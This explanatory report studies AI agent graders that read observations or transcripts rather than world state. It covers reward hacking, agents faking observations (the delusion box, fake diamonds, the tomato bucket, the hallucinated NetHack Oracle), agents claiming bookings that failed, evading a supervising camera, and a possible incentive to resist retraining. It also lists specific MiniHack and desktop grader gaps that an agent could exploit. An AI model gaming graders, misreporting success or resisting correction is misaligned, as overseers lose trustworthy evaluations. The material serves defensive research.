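# Graders that read an agent's observations instead of the state of the world

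## World state, observations and what a grader reads

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that works through a task in many steps. At each step, it receives some view of its environment and takes an action, until it stops. A grader, which may be a script, a classifier, another model or a person, then decides whether the agent succeeded. The grader can get its evidence from the environment itself, meaning the files, database rows or physical objects that the task was about. It can instead use what the agent saw and wrote along the way, which usually takes less work and is sometimes the only evidence available.

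*Interactive Reward Agent* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an office task where the difference matters. A user asks the agent to export a presentation from LibreOffice Impress, a free slide editor, as an image called res.png on the Desktop. The agent opens the export dialog, chooses PNG, enters the name and folder, and clicks Save. According to LibreOffice's help pages, exporting to PNG brings up further options after that click. The agent confirms them, the dialog closes, and the screen returns to the editor, with the same slide in the same place as before.

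That screen is compatible with several states of the disk. The Desktop folder may hold res.png with the right picture. It may hold nothing new, because the agent pressed Cancel at the last dialog or saved the file into Documents. Or it may hold a res.png with the wrong picture. According to an old LibreOffice bug report, image export writes only one slide of a longer deck, so an agent with the wrong slide selected would export the wrong one. An attentive judge might catch that last case by noticing which slide is on the screen, but the final screenshot doesn't help distinguish the other two.

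A grader can settle whether the task was done by looking at the disk. It lists the Desktop folder, opens res.png and compares it with a picture prepared in advance. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks with checks of this sort. For a task that involves saving a web page as a PDF, OSWorld's documentation describes a function that compares the agent's file with a PDF generated from the same address.

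### State, observation and channel

The *world state*, written s, is what is true in the environment, such as the files on the disk, the rows in a database or the positions of objects on a table. An *observation*, written o, is what the agent receives about that state, such as a screenshot, a camera image or a line of text. An observation function O maps the state to the observation, so o = O(s). It usually drops most of the state and sometimes distorts the rest. *A Systematic Survey of Text Worlds as Embodied Natural Language Environments* (2021) gives two examples. An agent that examines a locked container may get back "unknown", and an agent that checks the temperature of a cup of tea may get only a coarse reading.

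Researchers usually combine these pieces with the available actions, the rule by which actions change the state, and a reward to form a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Xie and colleagues describe OSWorld's tasks as POMDPs in which the state is the desktop environment and the observation is a screenshot, the accessibility tree (a structured text list of the interface's elements), or both. The agent and the grader need not share an observation function. For example, a grader can use a camera on the wall while the robot uses one on its wrist. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) starts with separate functions for the two, then merges them for simplicity.

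A grader can compute its verdict from the world state, written R(s), or from an observation, written R(o). A check of the form R(s) is *state-grounded*. Graders of the form R(o) often receive more than one observation, up to the whole *trajectory*, which is the full record of one attempt, including observations, actions and any text the agent wrote. *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents* (2026), for instance, defines the outcome score on the entire trajectory. OSWorld defines it on states and actions, because the correct action on an impossible task is to declare failure.

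For desktop tasks, Shi and colleagues write the two forms as

r = F_T(S_env) and r = G_θ(T, S_traj).

S_env is the environment after the attempt, and S_traj is the pair of initial and final screenshots. F is a script, and it has a subscript because each task T needs its own. G is a *VLM judge*, a vision-language model that takes images and text and judges whether the agent completed the task. G takes the task as an input, so a single G can judge all tasks.

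Improving the judge cannot remove every error from R(o). Suppose two states s₁ and s₂ produce the same observation, but the task is complete only in s₁. Then O(s₁) = O(s₂), so R(O(s₁)) = R(O(s₂)), and the verdict is wrong in one of the two states. For example, if ten attempts at the export all end on the same view of Impress but only seven leave the right file, a judge that sees only that view can do no better than accept all ten and be wrong three times. Doing better would require more evidence.

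The rest of the trajectory is more evidence, and it may often be enough. Frames from the middle of the run would show the file name and the folder in the dialog, but they would show only an attempt. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an action log records an attempted edit, whereas a file read can show whether the edit persisted, and that an operation can fail without any visible warning.

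A *channel* is a path by which evidence reaches the grader, and one run usually offers several. *Claw-Eval* (2026), an evaluation suite for agents, uses execution traces, logs from outside services, and snapshots of the environment after the run. Evidence from different channels can conflict. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a hypothetical flight-booking agent whose transcript ends with "Your flight has been booked", though the database may not hold a reservation. The guide uses the word "outcome" for whether the reservation exists in the database.

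The distinction between R(s) and R(o) is not always clear. Some OSWorld scripts fetch the accessibility tree of the running interface, the same kind of data the agents receive as an observation. This seems fine for a task such as opening a particular settings page, because what the screen displays is the fact the grader needs to check.

### Why so many graders read observations

A grader can compute R(s) only if it has access to the state, and otherwise it has to use R(o). On a test machine, the evaluator can read everything on the disk. On a live airline website, the reservation table belongs to the airline, and an outside evaluator sees only the pages. For a robot in a real kitchen, there is no table of object positions to query, so unless someone fits the room with trackers, camera images are about the closest substitute.

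Graders also read observations because checking the state takes more labour. Nine of OSWorld's authors, all with computer science backgrounds, wrote a setup configuration and an evaluation script for each of the 369 tasks, producing 134 distinct evaluation functions. To read the state, they sometimes had to open remote debugging ports in Chrome and the media player VLC, or use reverse-engineering tools to decrypt account information in the mail program Thunderbird. A VLM judge needs only the task instruction and screenshots. *OpenComputer* (2026) is a compromise between the two, with one inspection module for each application. It inspects state because many success conditions are in application state and never appear in a screenshot.

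Anthropic also lists trade-offs between types of grader. Graders written as code are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they can reject valid solutions that the programmer did not expect. Model-based graders can handle open-ended tasks, but their verdicts vary between runs and need calibration against human ones. Human graders are the gold standard, but they are slow and expensive. The type of grader is a separate matter from what it reads, since a person can judge a screenshot or open the file, and a script can match pixels or query a database.

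### Who can write to what the grader reads

Whether the grader reads the state or an observation of it is a separate question from whether the agent can alter what the grader reads, though people often confuse the two. *Write access* is the agent's ability to change what a channel carries without doing the task. The definition includes "without doing the task" because doing the task also changes what the grader reads, as it should.

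| | Agent lacks write access | Agent has write access |
|---|---|---|
| **Grader reads the state** | A shop's order table, which the agent can change only by placing orders through the site | The list of file names on the Desktop, when the agent has a command line and can create an empty res.png |
| **Grader reads an observation** | A screenshot of the shop's full order page, which a separate computer takes after the agent has finished | The agent's closing message that the flight is booked |

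When people call state checks safe and observations easy to fake, they tend to have the order table and the closing message in mind, but the other two cells are ordinary too. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes a setup close to the order table, in which the grader for its copies of websites reads the database and an audit log, never the transcript.

In the case of the empty res.png, the grader correctly detects a file of that name on the Desktop, but its verdict is wrong because the user wanted more than a file with the right name. Comparing the picture with a reference would catch this error, provided the agent cannot access the reference. *Claw-Eval* withholds its evaluation resources from the agent until judging time, presumably to prevent such access.

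The order page is the opposite case. It may lag behind the table, so a grader that reads it will sometimes be wrong, but an agent that can only use the shop's checkout cannot cause this error on purpose. This holds only if the page is complete. If the page leaves out the shoe size, an agent can order the wrong size and get the same page as a correct order, which counts as write access under the definition above. The two questions are therefore separate but related, because the more an observation leaves out, the more ways there are to produce it without doing the task.

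Write access does not imply intent. An agent may have it and never use it, or may use it by accident, as when it sincerely reports that a failed booking succeeded. In Everitt and colleagues' formal model, the agent's actions can alter the observation function itself. They give the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

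### Two directions of error

A *false acceptance* is a failed attempt that the grader marks as a success. Sun and colleagues describe a common case, in which the agent makes edits that look right on the screen but never saves them. A *false rejection* is a successful attempt that the grader marks as a failure. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the agent filled in a spreadsheet correctly from the command line, but the open window did not refresh, so a judge working from the screenshot rejected the attempt.

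State-grounded checks also err in both directions. Passing the empty res.png was a false acceptance. For an example of false rejection, Anthropic cites an audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. If a task asks for a script without saying where to put it, and the test checks only one location, a correct script saved elsewhere fails.

How much these errors matter depends on the use of the verdict. Suppose first that somebody wants to score a finished agent once. Let p be its true success rate, α the share of failed attempts that the grader accepts, and β the share of successful attempts that it rejects. The measured success rate is then

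m = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α.

With α and β both at 20%, an agent that truly succeeds half the time also scores 50%, because the errors cancel in the average even though one verdict in five is wrong. An agent that truly succeeds 10% of the time scores 26%, so weak agents look much better than they are. People can correct for this by labeling a sample of attempts by hand, estimating α and β from it, and solving for p = (m − α)/(1 − α − β), as long as the grader does better than chance.

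Training is different because the agent changes in response to the verdicts. In reinforcement learning, the agent attempts tasks many times, a grader gives each attempt a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the agent to make the behaviour in high-reward attempts more likely. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers had in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent receives and which is the only one the algorithm can use.

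As an idealised example, suppose a grader reads only the agent's closing message. In 99 attempts out of 100 the agent honestly tries to export the slide, succeeding 60% of the time and admitting failure otherwise. In the remaining attempt it bluffs, doing nothing and writing that the file is on the Desktop. This does little harm in a one-off evaluation, where the measured success rate is 60.4% and the true rate is 59.4%. Now suppose each new version of the agent learns to reproduce the mix of accepted attempts from the previous one. The grader accepts every bluff but only 60% of honest attempts, so each round multiplies the odds of bluffing by 1/0.6, or about 1.67. After ten rounds with the same grader, the agent bluffs in more than six attempts out of ten, and the share of failed attempts that the grader accepts has risen from about 2.5% to about 81%.

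Real training would also improve the honest tries, which slows this down, but the bluff keeps its advantage as long as honest tries sometimes fail. The result is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. The correction formula above also becomes unreliable, because a value of α measured before training no longer describes the trained agent.

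False rejections do less obvious harm in training. They discard good attempts and push the agent away from methods that work. Rejecting the stale spreadsheet teaches the agent to avoid the command line, or at best to refresh the window before stopping. If a grader rejects everything, all attempts earn the same reward and the agent has nothing to learn from. Sun and colleagues let their grader abstain when it cannot settle a task even with live access to the machine, so that unsupported verdicts do not become training labels.

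Developers often use the same grader to score finished agents and to provide reward when training new ones. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark of business workflows, offers its checks for both uses. An error rate that is acceptable for scoring may be far too high for training.

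## Gridworlds where the agent can change its own view

The bluffing agent in the last example controlled only its closing message. Theorists have studied a more extreme case, in which the agent can make its observations show whatever it chooses. They often use gridworlds, small boards of square cells on which an agent moves one cell at a time. The simulator holds the whole world state, so researchers can measure the gap between R(o) and R(s).

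### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imaginary device, the *delusion box*, that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a small program to the box. The world returns an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output. At first the program leaves the observation unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other program, including one that always outputs the same thing whatever the world returns.

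Ring and Orseau then asked which kinds of agent would use the box. The simplest case is a reinforcement-learning agent whose observation includes its reward, a number between 0 and 1. This agent can program the box to output a reward of 1 at every step. It doesn't know at the start whether a box exists, so it has to weigh the chance that it does. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, presents the argument as a comparison of two bounds. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r its average reward if it leaves the box alone.

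If the agent tries to use the box, it gets 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so

value of using the box ≥ P.

If it leaves the box alone, it gets r if the box exists and at most 1 if it doesn't, so

value of not using the box ≤ rP + (1 − P).

Using the box is certainly better once P > rP + (1 − P). Moving the terms in P to the left gives P(2 − r) > 1, or

P > 1/(2 − r).

With r = 0.6, the threshold is 1/1.4, or about 0.71. An agent with P = 0.8 is above it, since using the box is worth at least 0.8 and not using it is worth at most 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.68. These bounds can understate the value of using the box and overstate the value of not using it, so the agent may start using the box before P reaches the threshold.

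An agent that already does well needs to be more certain before it switches. With r = 0.9, the threshold rises to about 0.91. Better honest performance only delays the switch, though, because the threshold stays below 1 for every r below 1 and, as Hibbard notes, exploration can bring P as close to 1 as one likes.

The argument applies to idealised agents. Ring and Orseau modelled theirs on AIXI, a mathematical ideal that weighs every computable environment and that no computer can run. They offered "arguments" instead of full proofs. A real agent might never find the box, but the argument does show that an agent that finds it and maximises this reward has no reason not to use it.

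In this first case, the box overwrites the reward. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent is closer to the graders in the rest of this report, because its goal is a test on the sequence of observations. Its utility halves with every step of delay. Suppose the agent is certain to reach the goal honestly in ten steps, but the box can produce a passing sequence of observations in seven. Faking is then worth at least P × 2⁻⁷ and honest work is worth 2⁻¹⁰, so the agent fakes to save time once P exceeds 1/8.

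They also considered an agent that gets utility for predicting its next observation. This agent would use the box to produce a predictable sequence. Only an agent that seeks knowledge, meaning observations that rule out hypotheses about its environment, would avoid constant use, since it learns nothing about the world behind the box from output it programmed itself. Hibbard points out that this agent's utility function is very specialised, but designers need a remedy that works for many tasks.

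### Fake diamonds

In Everitt and colleagues' rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent pushes objects by walking into them, and its task is to bring diamonds to a goal area. It sees only the four cells to its upper right, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the most recent view of the goal area. Visiting one special cell adds a fake diamond to a visible cell, and visiting another adds a fake rock. The fakes follow the agent around, and Everitt and colleagues compare them to little pictures taped to a camera lens. Adding a fifth fake removes them all. The grid has only one real diamond, so the agent gets the most reward by filling its view with four fake diamonds and then going to the goal area.

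They call this *RF-input tampering* (RF stands for reward function). A reward function relies on some relationship between its input and the features of the world that matter for the task. This relationship can vary harmlessly, as when a robot turns its head. Tampering means changing it beyond the range the designers intended. The definition refers to task-relevant features because a camera with a photograph held in front of it still correctly shows what is in front of it, even though the photograph blocks its view of the features that matter.

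In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the reward function instead of its input. In another version of the grid, one number sets the reward for each diamond and a second sets the reward for each rock. The agent can flip either number between −1 and +1 by standing on a cell. An agent that maximises reward sets both to +1 and collects everything. The reward function then counts the rocks correctly but gives them the wrong value, whereas with the fake diamonds it gives the right value to diamonds that don't exist.

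The distinction matters because a remedy for one may fail against the other. Designers can discourage reward function tampering by having the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function, so that changing the function later gains it nothing. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for an agent that can rewrite its own code. This remedy does not protect against fake diamonds, because the current reward function already counts them. Ring and Orseau likewise note that the Gödel machine would not keep an agent away from the delusion box.

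### What the causal diagram shows

Everitt and colleagues analyse these incentives with a *causal influence diagram*, a graph whose nodes are the agent's actions, features of the world and rewards, and whose arrows mark possible causal influence. The diagram for RF-input tampering contains the path

A₁ → Θᴼ₂ → O₂ → R₂.

The agent's first action, A₁, can affect Θᴼ₂, which describes how the world appears at the second step. In the grid, this includes the fakes in view. Θᴼ₂ affects the observation O₂, which affects the reward R₂.

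An agent has an *instrumental goal* to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would raise its reward. If a diagram has no path from an action through a node to a reward, the agent cannot gain reward by influencing that node. A path alone does not prove that an incentive exists, because an arrow only allows for influence, and the actual effect may be zero. Establishing the incentive in the diamond grid also requires knowing that four fakes earn more reward than one real diamond.

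When the agent and the reward function share an observation, tampering also makes it harder for the agent to act well, because the agent needs O₂ to choose its next action. If the grader has its own camera, the agent can tamper with the grader's view and keep its own intact. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a separate camera therefore strengthens the net incentive to tamper, assuming the agent can still interfere with that camera.

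In *Camera Dropbox*, a gridworld in *MONA* (2025), the agent has to push a block into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in. Each block in the hole earns a reward of 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The agent can push one of the two blocks in front of the camera and then collect more than one reward. Because the camera determines when the episode ends and does not count the blocks, the example is more about evading supervision than about faking success. It builds on an earlier toy problem by Stuart Armstrong, in which the supervisor had a partial view, the same weakness that lets a trained policy mislead a grader.

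### Utility defined on a learned model

Hibbard's remedy is to compute utility from the agent's model of the world, so that the agent can't raise it just by changing an observation. He uses his dogs as an example. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs themselves. Watching a film doesn't change his opinion of how they are, because he knows the film is make-believe.

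The agent first spends a training period learning how its environment works. From its history h of actions and observations, it picks the program q that best explains that history, with a preference for shorter programs. It then computes utility from the variables inside q. The designer can't refer to these variables directly, because the agent hasn't learned them yet, and so writes a description for the agent to match to them later. One of Hibbard's examples is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", which requires the agent to find both John Smith and his health in its model. The history usually leaves the hidden variables uncertain, so the agent averages over their possible values:

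u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

where z is a possible history of the model's internal states.

In Hibbard's worked example, the world consists of three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. The agent normally sees s and v, but it has a switch that replaces both readings with values it chooses, which serves as a delusion box. It scores 1 at each step if it correctly guesses r, which it can't see. The value of r always equals the previous value of s, so an agent that watches s can guess r perfectly. The next value of s follows a fixed rule 99% of the time. If the agent flips the switch for one step, it has to infer s from the rule, and its next guess is right only 99% of the time. Its guesses get worse the longer it leaves the switch on. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model never flips the switch.

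The proof relies on the 1% of surprises. Hibbard notes that in a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe, so under this argument it has no reason to keep its view clear. Faking observations still wouldn't raise its utility, but it might stop observing. He also acknowledges that he demonstrates the approach with examples and does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

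The remedy also assumes that the designer's description picks out the right part of the learned model. The description may match nothing in the model, or several things, and the model itself may be wrong. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, a web page on Hibbard's proposal, gives the example of an agent that models a pistol as a hair dryer and shoots itself while trying to dry its hair. The page presents this as a serious failure, but a much simpler one than self-delusion. The two failures can coincide, though. If an agent's model represents the taped pictures as real diamonds, the agent will collect pictures and its utility function will give this a high value.

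Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, accept that such agents avoid tampering but doubt that designers can write the utility function, because it has to take the agent's internal representation as input. In a neural network, that representation may be unreadable. The agent could instead learn the utility function from rewards, but it may then tamper with the evidence about which utility function is correct.

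In their example, a chess agent can either keep the position neutral or lose. It assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 under both hypotheses. If the agent loses on purpose and rigs its sensor to report +1, the report rules out the first hypothesis, and the agent concludes that losing was good. It can foresee this conclusion when planning, so the plan has an expected value of 1, compared with 0 for staying neutral.

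Everitt and Hutter's fix allows only actions after which the rewards the agent expects to see match those implied by its beliefs about the utility function. Rigging the sensor fails this test because the agent expects to see +1 for certain but gives losing only a 1/3 chance of being worth +1. Without the rigging, losing is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent stays neutral. In their toy experiment with 20 states, an ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with a rigged sensor. In most settings, the constrained agent could choose only states with accurate sensors. Their result covers a single action followed by a single reward, and the designers need to identify at least a few states in which the sensor is certainly accurate.

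### Rewards based on history or on belief

Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies that change the reward function's input. The first is a *history-based reward*, computed from all actions and observations so far. In the diamond grid, the last view of four fakes looks excellent, but the history includes the visits to the special cell. The reward function could give reward only for moving up once and then right until the real diamond is in the goal area.

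More generally, if some fixed policy reliably does the task, then a history-based reward function exists that rewards only that policy. This guarantees very little in practice, because a designer who could write down the right sequence of actions could program the agent to follow it without a reward. A useful reward function has to reward success achieved in ways nobody listed in advance, which is difficult when the agent can influence its observations. In a random or unfamiliar environment, the observations also have to contain some information about the task.

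The second is a *belief-based reward*, which generalises Hibbard's idea. An agent that plans ahead often keeps a *belief state*, a summary of its history that it uses to predict future observations. The reward function reads this summary instead of the latest observation. After taping four fake diamonds to its lens, the agent can still predict what it would see if it cleared them by adding a fifth. It must keep track of the real diamond to do this, so its belief state includes the diamond's location even while its view is false.

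This works only if the truth affects something the agent may observe later. If the fakes were permanent and covered everything, a model could learn to predict observations without representing the real diamond. A belief state also can't contain more information than the history it summarises, so it is convenient but adds no evidence.

The reward function must also interpret the belief state correctly. If the agent is 90% confident that the diamond is in the goal area, one model might encode this as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained model as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function written for the first model would reward the opposite behaviour after retraining, even though the world had not changed. An agent that anticipates this may have an incentive to resist retraining. Everitt and colleagues show that the incentive disappears if the agent plans as though its present model will stay in use. Their proof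 assumes that the reward function is fixed and that the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Even then, the agent may find belief states that the reward function misreads. Everitt and colleagues offer these results as design principles and leave experiments to later work.

### Tomato watering

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes an environment built to test the problem on real learning algorithms. The agent waters tomato plants by walking onto their cells, and each watered tomato has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The reward at each step depends on how many tomatoes appear to be watered. One cell contains a bucket, and when the agent stands there, the bucket covers its head and all the tomatoes look watered, though none of them has changed.

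Leike and colleagues gave each environment a second score, the *performance function*, which the agent never sees. In the tomato-watering environment, it measures how many tomatoes are really watered. The reward the agent sees is R(o), and the performance function is R(s).

Leike and colleagues trained A2C and Rainbow, both recent algorithms at the time, each with a small neural network of two hidden layers. They ran each algorithm for one million steps on each of 20 random seeds and dropped the worst quarter of the runs to reduce noise. Both algorithms learned to collect high visible reward by altering their observations, and both scored poorly on the hidden measure. The researchers said this was to be expected, since neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with a faulty reward. They had to tune the algorithms considerably to get even the visible reward up. The experiment is now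 mainly of historical interest, as a demonstration that agents can learn to alter their own observations through ordinary training.

Leike and colleagues raise the objection that the test is unfair, asking how the agent could know that the bucket isn't an ingenious solution, such as a sprinkler that waters everything at once. They reply that designers do misspecify rewards, and that they want agents that follow the spirit of an objective. They also mention methods that let an agent learn about a state's reward from elsewhere, so it can compare sources and discard corrupted ones.

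In this environment, the agent can gather some of the evidence itself. A watered tomato that nobody tends for 50 steps has about a 22% chance of still being wet (0.97⁵⁰). An agent that steps off the bucket cell after 50 steps will see mostly dry plants, whereas a working sprinkler would have kept them wet. An agent with Hibbard's kind of utility function could use this difference. A2C and Rainbow maximise the visible reward, so the difference only gives them a reason to step back onto the bucket.

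In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) reran the environment with four language models from 2025, giving them the grid as text. They averaged each model's scores over 100 episodes, spread across five random seeds.

| Model | Visible reward | Hidden performance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.72 | 3.64 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.26 | 3.41 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.01 | 5.01 |
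| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.78 | 3.78 |

Qwen3-235B-Instruct's two scores were identical on every seed, so it presumably never entered the bucket cell, and it also watered the most tomatoes. Çağatan and Zhao describe the large gaps for the two GPT models as consistent with exploiting the observation channel. The gaps are weak evidence of reward hacking, because the prompt contained only the grid, the agent's symbol and the possible moves, with no mention of a task or a reward. A model that wandered onto an unusual cell and stayed there would produce the same gap.

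Çağatan and Zhao did test the effect of missing instructions in another gridworld, a boat race. Telling Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.06 to 21.96. They conclude that the instructions are not the main issue, since Qwen3-235B-Thinking reached 48.42 without them, but the instructions made a large difference for the Instruct model. They also trained smaller models with reinforcement learning, but not in the tomato gridworld, so their study doesn't show whether training would teach a language model to seek out the bucket.

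Researchers still use the tomato grid to test remedies, though often in altered form. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024) and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the deceptive cell is a sprinkler that makes the tomatoes look watered when they are not. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) describes it as a large bonus at one location. The difference may not matter to an algorithm that learns only from reward numbers. But a bonus doesn't give the agent a false view, so this version can't test a remedy that depends on the agent recognizing one.

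In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) implement the idea of judging changes by the agent's current values. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, their method simulates further training with and without that experience. It then scores the two resulting policies with the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. Over ten seeds on the tomato grid, the learner without this check exploited the bucket, while the learner with it did about as well on the hidden measure as one trained on the true reward.

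The method needs initial data free of hacking, which Opryshko and colleagues collected in a copy of the grid without the bucket. For the tomatoes, they also supplied a "non-delusional" model of the environment for scoring the two policies, so the simulated agent saw the real condition of the plants even with the bucket on its head. Without this model, using the bucket would presumably have scored well under the agent's current values, just as fake diamonds do under the current reward function. The result therefore shows that the check works when it has accurate observations, which a designer outside a simulator would have to obtain some other way.

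## MiniHack, where rewards are read from the game screen

The tomato grid's designers wrote the whole simulator, so they could count the wet plants directly. Designers who build on somebody else's software often take rewards from what it displays. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, shows what can go wrong. The player sees a map made of text characters and descends through more than 50 randomly generated levels to fetch an amulet and escape with it.

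*The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli et al., 2020) introduced NLE, a reinforcement learning testbed made from the game NetHack. *MiniHack the Planet* (Samvelyan, Kirk et al., 2021) introduced MiniHack, which is built on NLE and lets researchers set small tasks using NetHack's roughly 450 items and more than 580 monsters.

Researchers still use MiniHack. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on seven MiniHack tasks. Its success rate was 55 percentage points higher on average when it could call prewritten skills such as "explore" than when it had to choose every keystroke. *Revisiting The NetHack Learning Environment* (2026) tests changes to the interface on custom MiniHack tasks, one of which rewards the agent for picking up only the gem named "pick me up".

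At each step, NLE gives the agent several fields:

- The **map** is a grid of 21 by 79 cells with one symbol in each. MiniHack can add a short description of every cell, such as "closed door".
- The **message line** describes recent events in words, such as "You kill the newt!"
- The **status line** is a list of 25 numbers, including the agent's coordinates, health, hunger, depth and score.

All of these are observations, but some reflect the world state more closely than others. The map shows only the top thing in each cell, and only where the player has explored. The status line mostly copies numbers that the game engine stores internally.

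### Rewards from the message line

According to MiniHack's *Reward Function* page, the default reward is 1 for reaching the staircase down. For other goals, the designer adds events to a reward manager. The simplest is a message event, which has a list of phrases and gives a reward if any of them appears anywhere in the message line.

The eat event is a message event with a ready-made list of messages. In MiniHack's code, the list for an apple contains "This apple is delicious", "Blecch! Rotten food!", "last bite of your meal", "Delicious! Must be a Macintosh!" and "Core dumped." The list for a pear also includes "Core dumped."

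An agent that is supposed to eat an apple could therefore pass by eating a pear, biting into something rotten, or finishing some other meal. These cases come from reading the code, not from reported exploits, and someone would have to play the game to check what it prints in each. The game does print some of these phrases. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) lists messages from recorded games, including "Core dumped." and "This orange is delicious!"

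The check can also miss a real meal. It needs an exact match, so a phrase missing one space would never match. The phrase could also be gone before the check reads the line, because NLE by default moves on to the next message when the game pauses to show more.

A correct message may not prove that the agent completed the task. In one of Samvelyan and colleagues' examples, an apple lies at the centre of a labyrinth next to a sleeping minotaur. The agent is supposed to find a wand of death, kill the minotaur and eat the apple. The reward is based on the ordinary eat event, which doesn't record which apple the agent ate. A NetHack character's starting items depend on its role, and a character that started with an apple could eat it on the first turn without entering the labyrinth. Like the empty res.png, this would pass because the check leaves out part of what the designer wanted.

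MiniHack's other ready-made message events have similar gaps, again judging from the code:

| Event | Phrase | Could pass without the intended event | Could miss the intended event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill a monster | "You kill the" + name | A black naga hatchling counts as a black naga | A trap kills the monster, or the agent can't see it and the game calls it "it" |
| Wield a weapon | name + "(weapon in hand)" | The agent starts with the weapon in hand and uses the command that displays it | The agent wields a stack, which the game calls "daggers" |
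| Wear armour | "You are now wearing a" + name | No obvious case | The name starts with a vowel, as in "an orcish helm" |
| Wear an amulet | "amulet (being worn)." | The agent already wears one and displays it | The full name continues after "amulet", as in "amulet of life saving" |

The gap for armour would make the reward impossible to earn, and a researcher would probably notice that quickly. The naga case is more worrying, because training would appear to work while the agent learned to kill the weaker monster.

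Message events would be even easier to trigger falsely if the agent could write the text itself, for example by engraving the phrase on the floor and then reading it. MiniHack cancels text-input prompts by default, which should block this.

### Rewards from position

A location event is supposed to detect when the agent is standing on something, such as a sink. The map shows only the top thing in each cell, so an agent standing on a sink hides it. MiniHack searches the descriptions of all the cells for the word "sink", and if it finds none, it counts the agent as standing on the sink.

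The check assumes that the agent is on a sink whenever no sink is visible. Standing on the only sink does hide it, but a sink can be invisible for other reasons. A comment in the code warns that the object must exist on the map, but the agent must also have discovered it. If the sink is in an unexplored room, the check passes on the first step.

Samvelyan and colleagues give the example of a small room with a sink, a goblin, an apple and a dagger, where the agent gets a penalty of 1 for standing on the sink. The check depends on whether a sink is visible on the screen, so the agent is also penalized if the goblin walks over the sink and covers it. If there are two sinks, the agent can stand on one without being penalized, because the other is still visible.

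Another event combines a place with an action, such as praying at an altar. It requires the agent to give the right command while no altar is visible, then press "y" on the next step to confirm, but it never checks whether the prayer took place. The "y" key also means "move north-west", so if a command needs no confirmation, as is presumably the case for sitting down, the agent earns the reward only if it happens to move north-west next.

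The coordinate event is much better. It compares the agent's coordinates in the status line with a target. It still has the form R(o), but the engine writes the agent's actual position into the status line, so two different positions on a given level can't produce the same coordinates. The agent can change these numbers only by moving, which is what the task requires.

The event doesn't check which level the agent is on, so an agent that fell through a trapdoor and reached the same coordinates one floor down would pass. A designer could easily add the level number to the check, since the status line includes it. The missing check rarely matters in MiniHack, because an episode ends when the agent reaches the stairs down.

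MiniHack marks an episode as successful if the agent reaches the stairs, even when the designer has set a different goal. If the goal is to eat an apple, an agent that ignores the apple and walks to the stairs gets no reward for eating, but a researcher who relies on the final status would count the episode as a success.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

An agent exploited a flaw in NLE's own oracle task. The task is to get next to the Oracle, a character several levels down. According to *Wireheading and Misalignment by Composition on NetHack* (D'Oro, 2023), the check tests whether the Oracle's symbol is in a cell near the agent's symbol.

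Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent on the sum of the task reward and a reward from a second model. They had trained that model on the preferences of Llama 2, a language model, between pairs of game messages. The agent succeeded in about 30% of attempts at a task on which nobody had reported meaningful progress without human demonstrations. (*AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), gives the figure as 40%.) When the researchers examined its behavior, they found that the agent almost never left the first level.

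Instead, the agent survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which causes hallucinations that make monsters look like other creatures. The agent then stood next to a monster without attacking it until the monster looked like the Oracle, and NLE marked the task complete.

A commenter on D'Oro's post doubted that this could work so often. With about 385 monster types, a 30% chance of seeing the Oracle would take about 137 turns next to a monster ((1 − 1/385)¹³⁷ ≈ 0.70), and a beginner's character would be unlikely to survive that long. One of *Motif*'s lead authors replied that pressing Enter changes the hallucination without any game time passing, so the agent could keep pressing it without giving the monster a turn to attack.

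This is the same kind of tampering as the fake diamonds, but nobody designed the oracle task to test for it. If hallucination changes the message line as it does the map, MiniHack's kill events have the same weakness, because any monster could briefly appear under the right name.

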